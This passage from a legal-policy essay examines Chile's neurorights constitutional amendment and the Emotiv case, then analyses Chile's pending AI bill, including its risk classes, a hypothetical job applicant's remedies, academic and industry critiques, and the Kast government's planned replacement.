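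The senators answered in their motion that rights have appeared gradually through history, as people came to need them. Two American lawyers formulated the modern right to privacy in 1890, and data protection grew out of it after computers arrived, first in German and Swedish statutes of the early 1970s and then in court rulings. Chile had added personal data to number 4 in 2018, although the same number already protected private life. If that addition was worthwhile, mentioning brain data isn't absurd. Amunátegui Perelló (2025), a professor at the Universidad Católica, goes further, arguing in *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos* that existing technological systems make neurorights necessary.

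Colombara's reason for placing the amendment under integrity is that a device might do more than read the brain. Reading it invades privacy, but neuroscientists' experiments suggest that a device could also change what is in the brain, which privacy law barely addresses. This is perhaps the supporters' best point, though it is a better argument for strong protection of mental integrity than for a new paragraph, since number 1 already covered psychological integrity.

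The precedent of data protection only partly supports the case for the amendment. Data protection became useful because statutes set out who had to do what and gave people specific powers over their information. The neurorights amendment still lacks such provisions.

### Vague words and distant risks

Zaror Miralles and colleagues complain that "brain activity" and "brain information" have no settled meaning in Chilean law. They also worry that the more rights a constitution lists, the less each may count, and that a free-standing neuroright could protect people less than the old rights, which come with treaties and decades of case law. This last worry applies mainly to the original plan for separate rights, because Congress ended up attaching the paragraph to the existing right to integrity, and the Emotiv judges read it together with privacy and international law.

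The motion's sponsors defended a broadly worded right, arguing that the technology would keep changing and that legislators and judges could fill in the content. That was reasonable while the neuroprotection bill was advancing, but the bill has since stalled, so judges have to define the right alone, one case at a time.

Some critics object to the focus on the brain itself. Pablo López-Silva, a philosopher at the Universidad de Valparaíso, argues that it credits one organ with emotions and freedom, which belong to the whole person. Villavicencio, Zaror Miralles and Salas Venegas likewise find philosophical simplifications in both of the 2020 proposals. A supporter can accept these objections and still want to protect brain recordings, just as a law can protect medical records without assuming that a person is identical to a blood sample. López-Silva's practical question is harder to answer.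 If someone consents to a change in the brain and suffers severe psychological harm, has anyone violated a right? The answer is not obvious under either the amendment or a rule based on consent.

Critics also called the risks speculative. In January 2021 Rómulo Fuentes, a neuroscientist at the Universidad de Chile, wrote that science was far from being able to decode or modify a thought, if such a thing was possible at all. That assessment is now somewhat dated, since by 2023 researchers were using brain implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts at speech into text, though a consumer headband is much cruder. But Girardi's complaint did not depend on mind-reading, because a company can keep, lose or sell a recording even if no one can yet interpret it well.

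### Was it politics?

The harshest criticism comes from Belisario and colleagues, who say that neurorights have served more as a political tool than as legal protection. They think the Emotiv case was staged to lend legitimacy to the pending bill. In their view, Girardi, a doctor and former president of the Senate who had promoted the amendment, didn't need protection from the contract because he knew what he was buying and accepted the terms.

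Much of this is plausible as a description, and Emotiv made a similar complaint in court. But people who want to clarify the law often arrange a test case, and Belisario and colleagues grant that strategic litigation can be a powerful way to secure rights. If the terms were inadequate for an expert, they were hardly adequate for an ordinary customer. A stronger criticism is that publicity has replaced regulation. Yuste praised the amendment as the world's first constitutional protection of brain activity and promised to help with the bill that was to follow. More than five years after that bill was introduced, Chile still had no detailed rules.

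The critics' evidence also needs some discounting. Zaror, Villavicencio and Zúñiga have co-written papers on the subject in various combinations, so those papers are not independent of one another, and the 2026 article explicitly sets aside authors who see concrete benefits in the reforms. Girardi, Yuste and Colombara, who defend the project, all contributed to it.

Belisario and colleagues would prefer technical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority lets firms test new technology under supervision and adjusts the rules as it learns. Both would be easier to correct than a constitution and probably better suited to devices that change every year. But they alone would not have given Girardi a way to get his recordings deleted. He needed an enforceable right for that, though one that existed before the amendment would have been enough.

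## How would Chile's AI bill protect people's rights?

The AI bill relies more on duties for the companies and public bodies that build or use AI than on rights that individuals can enforce, such as Girardi's. A regulator could fine those that broke these duties. Under the government's text of May 2024, a person harmed by a system could complain to the regulator or sue for damages, but had no clear right to an explanation or a new decision. In late 2026 the bill was still in the Senate, and the government in office since March wanted to replace it.

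### From permits to duties

The first version of the bill was much stricter with companies. The deputy Tomás Lagomarsino introduced it in April 2023 as a motion, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino Guzmán, 2023). It was based on the European Union's draft AI rules and used the neurorights amendment as a guiding principle. The motion required anyone developing, selling or using an AI system in Chile to first get permission from a national commission, which had 60 days to respond. Permits lasted five years, and a substantial change to the system required a new application. The motion set a fine of 200 UTM (a tax unit worth roughly US$75) for breaking the rules and a prison sentence of more than five years for using a banned system.

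The motion was hardly workable. It defined a user as any person or company that used an AI system, so a student would have needed a permit to use a chatbot. The commission's members would have been unpaid. The motion was strict, but it gave people harmed by AI no way to complain or claim damages, even though its preamble listed civil liability among its aims.

President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress its own bill on 7 May 2024 and dropped the permits. The accompanying message, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), argued that AI changes too quickly for a detailed statute, and that Congress should set broad standards and leave the rest to regulations. Congress merged the two bills. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique by three academics at the Universidad Católica, reports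 that a committee of deputies then heard more than 35 people and organisations, the government amended the text five times, and the bill shrank to 18 permanent articles from more than 30. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws.

### Four classes of risk

The bill sorts uses of AI by risk, which the 2024 text defines as the probability of harm to people combined with its severity. That text had these classes:

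| Class | What belongs in it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation, discriminatory social scoring, bulk collection of facial images, reading emotions at work or school | Total ban, with some exceptions | 20,000 UTM |
| High | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, consumers or the environment | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, security | 10,000 UTM |
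| Limited | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error when people interact with the system | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM |
| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | None |

The bill named the banned uses and left the science ministry to list the high-risk and limited-risk systems in a regulation, due within a year of the law's publication. An advisory council of officials, academics, industry and civil society would propose the list and update it at least every two years. The deputies later removed the council from the bill.

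The data protection agency would enforce the bill. The government chose the agency because AI systems depend on data, but that only partly justifies the choice, because an AI system that mismanages a city's water supply could do great harm without using anyone's personal data.

Some of the bill's exceptions are wide. The defence ministry could exempt military systems by a secret resolution. The government's 2024 text banned real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, but let police and prosecutors use it to prevent, investigate or punish any crime. The 2023 motion had allowed it for nearly as many purposes but required a court order, so it protected people more on this point. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, which relays the Senate's summary of the current text, describes the exceptions as very limited.

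### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company in Santiago buys American software that ranks job applicants, and interviews only the top 20. A woman ranked 150th suspects that the software penalises career breaks. Under the 2024 text of the bill, her case would go roughly as follows.

The law would cover the employer because it uses the system in Chile, and the vendor because the rankings take effect there. Two of the bill's bans could be relevant. One covers systems that rate people by their social behaviour, economic status or personality, known or inferred, if the score leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment. Read literally, this could cover software that infers an applicant's personality from her CV and marks her down for it. The other covers reading emotions in workplaces, which might include software that analyses faces in video interviews. This second ban may have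 been dropped, since Amunátegui and colleagues report that a later version of the bill defined emotion recognition but didn't use the term anywhere else.

If no ban applies, the software is probably high-risk, because discrimination in hiring affects fundamental rights. The 2023 motion named recruitment as high-risk, but the 2024 text left that classification to the ministry and applied the high-risk duties only to systems on the ministry's list. Those duties would therefore protect her only if the list covered the software. The Senate's summary of the current text, as CNN Chile reports it, mentions stricter obligations for AI in employment.

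Once the software is on the list, the companies must assess its risks throughout its life, manage the training data in a way that suits its purpose, keep logs and let trained people supervise it. The employer must also monitor how it performs in use. If the software breaks the rules, the companies must switch it off, withdraw it or recall it at once. The 2023 motion required the data to be checked for bias. The 2024 text was vaguer and required data governance as far as technically possible.

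None of this guarantees that the applicant will learn that a machine ranked her. The duty to disclose the use of a machine applies to systems that people interact with, and she only sent in a CV. High-risk systems must be reasonably understandable to operators and their "recipients", but the text does not define "recipients", so it is unclear whether an applicant counts as one.

If she does find out, she can complain to the agency. It can demand records from the companies and question their staff, and it must finish any sanctions case within six months. It can fine the companies up to 10,000 UTM, or about US$750,000, but the fine would not compensate her or get her an interview. If she thinks the agency's decision is unlawful and harms her, she has 15 days to challenge it in a court of appeals.

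She can also sue. A civil court could stop the harmful practice, award damages, order measures to prevent it from happening again and make the loser pay to publish the judgment in a newspaper. The government's message describes this as liability for fault, so she would have to prove that someone had been careless and that this had harmed her. That is difficult when 150 people applied for the same job, and although the bill lets the agency demand the companies' records, it doesn't let her do so.

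The new data protection statute, Law 21.719, may be more useful to her. It lets people object to decisions based on automated processing that significantly affect them, and ask for an explanation and human review. The employer could still answer that a recruiter had looked at the ranking and made the decision.

### Ethics, risk and rights in one text

The applicant's options come from three different ways of governing AI. Ethics-based governance guides conduct through principles and voluntary codes that no court enforces. Risk-based regulation grades duties by possible harm. Rights-based regulation gives people enforceable entitlements, with remedies when someone breaches them. The 2024 text has elements of each:

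| Approach | Where it appears | What the applicant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based | The general principles in article 4 and official guidance on them | Ask the employer to respect the principles, with no penalty if it refuses |
| Risk-based | The classes, bans, high-risk duties and fines | Report a breach, which may lead to a fine |
| Rights-based | The agency's duty to resolve complaints, and the civil action | Get a ruling on her complaint, or sue to stop the practice and recover damages |

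Article 4 obliges companies to observe eight principles, including human oversight, explainability and non-discrimination, but it can still be placed under ethics because the bill's list of offences omits them. A company that ignored the explainability principle would not be fined unless it also broke a specific duty. A judge might still use the principles to decide whether a company had been careless.

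A big advantage of risk-based rules is that they can protect people in the applicant's position who never discover the harm, because the vendor has to look for problems before anyone complains. Enforcing a right depends on someone who knows about the breach, has evidence and can take on the trouble of a case.

The weakness of the bill's duties is that they manage harm across a population. A vendor might follow every procedure, reduce discrimination to a low rate and satisfy the regulator, while its software still treats some applicants unfairly. The low overall rate does not give those applicants a remedy. The 2024 text refers to fundamental rights throughout, but mostly to measure how dangerous a system is, and much less often as something a person can invoke. Managing risk is compatible with giving people rights they can invoke, and the bill would protect people better if it added a right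 to an explanation and a review to its existing duties.

Congress is also considering a bill on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that is more clearly rights-based. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in general in July 2026 with 128 votes in favour. According to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), the bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and people who create content.

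The 2024 AI bill offers Indigenous peoples very little. Its principles include cultural diversity, but the text never mentions Indigenous peoples, control over data about them or a duty to consult them, and it reserved no seat for them on the advisory council. Amunátegui and colleagues, who review the objections to the bill, do not name Millaleo among the critics.

### Does Chile need a general AI law?

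The Boric government argued that companies need legal certainty and the public needs protection, and that graded duties can provide both because most uses of AI pose little danger. It pointed to the EU's law and to what it saw as an international consensus on regulating by risk. It also wanted regulatory sandboxes, where a company that followed the agreed plan in good faith would not be fined but would still have to pay for any damage to others.

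Amunátegui and colleagues think the bill's whole design is mistaken. They compare a general AI law to a general law on electricity or mathematics, because the danger depends on how the technology is used. A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists surgeons raises questions of medical liability. They would amend each sector's laws and leave supervision to the regulators who already know that sector.

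The bill also classifies uses, so the electricity comparison is less damaging than it sounds. The worry about overlap is more serious, because a bank or hospital could end up answering to two regulators with different demands. The 2024 text let companies build the bill's risk management into procedures that other laws already required, which would save some paperwork but would not settle which regulator prevails.

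They also object that nobody can assign a general-purpose model to a class in advance, because the same model might be used to write emails and to screen CVs. Classifying each use separately is a reasonable answer for an employer who decides to screen CVs with the model, but it works less well for the developer, who may not know how customers are using it.

They argue that Chile should not borrow from Europe because it is a small market with fewer resources and a shorter history of data protection, and so needs something simpler, and because the European model is already having problems in Europe. They cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which warned of uncertainty and higher costs, and expected that the EU might delay its rules. The EU has since delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July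 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. This supports the view that the rules are hard to put into practice. But because those duties have not yet applied, it is too early to tell whether they stifle innovation or protect anyone.

Industry raised similar objections. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Amazon found the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad, and that ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America, warned of an administrative burden and of legal uncertainty over risk classes and civil liability. In their account, neither estimates the cost. The science ministry replied that the bill requires no prior authorisation and that compliance would be checked only afterwards. Companies would not need a permit, but they would still have to prepare documentation and risk controls before selling a high-risk system. The 2024 text also allowed lighter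 standards for small firms, and *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's website, mentions a working group with industry.

Other critics wanted more protection. The Transparency Council, the public body that oversees access to official information, considered the provisions on transparency and explainability insufficient. Experts consulted in 2024 recommended more audits and direct reports to the agency, so that it would not have to wait for complaints. This would help job applicants more than a larger fine, since most of them will never know they have grounds to complain. It would also require money, and critics had already warned that the bill gave the agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. This may be the most damaging objection, because the duties for high-risk systems would have little effect if nobody checked compliance.

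### Would stronger liability work better?

Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing risk classes with common technical standards for building AI, and having the courts decide who pays when something goes wrong. A company certified as complying with a recognised international standard would be legally presumed to have taken due care. They argue that this would reward good engineering and compensate victims, whereas the bill offers victims no reparation. That last claim is not true of the 2024 text, which allowed people to sue for damages, though it may be true of a later version.

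The proposal would probably make the applicant's case harder, because she would have to overcome the presumption in favour of a vendor with a certificate. The academics do suggest shifting the burden of proof to a company that destroys technical evidence or fails to keep its system traceable, which would help in the worst cases. They are less clear about liability in general. They want claimants to prove fault and oppose broad strict liability (liability without fault), but later expect courts to develop criteria for strict liability.

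They also recognise that digital technology often causes small harms to many people, and that these harms are hard to price and seldom worth a lawsuit. This is a good argument against relying so heavily on courts. Collective actions, which they mention in connection with consumer law, might partly solve this problem.

Their plan for the state is better. Before a public body used AI to allocate benefits or decide on people's rights, it would have to register the system and have it audited, and anyone interested could request the report. People would have a right to reasons they could understand for what the system predicted or recommended about them. This is more than the 2024 text gave anyone, but it would not bind private employers. Amunátegui, who has also defended neurorights, evidently objects more to the bill's method than to new rights in themselves.

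### The Kast government's replacement

President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different law. In late August 2026 his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and criticised its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the government planned to replace the entire text within days and was looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts warned it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

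According to Amunátegui and colleagues, Singapore has no law that regulates AI directly. It relies on rules for particular sectors, data protection law and official frameworks that impose no specific obligations on AI developers or users. Following Singapore closely would move Chile towards ethics-based governance. The Universidad Católica academics also want fewer duties in advance, but they would add technical standards and a stronger basis for liability. If the government reduced the duties without adding these, the job applicant could lose her right to complain to the agency and get nothing in return.

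The replacement took longer than planned. Corvalán's *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (2026) reports that it was still in preparation in late September, when Lincolao led a delegation to Washington. By early November, the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports that one dispute was over 100 per cent accelerated depreciation, a tax break that would let technology firms write off investments immediately.

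The Senate's science committee had been waiting for the new text. When it did not arrive, the committee voted unanimously in November to approve the general idea of the existing bill, which sent it to the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December 2026 as the deadline for amendments and expected the ministry to submit its own by then.
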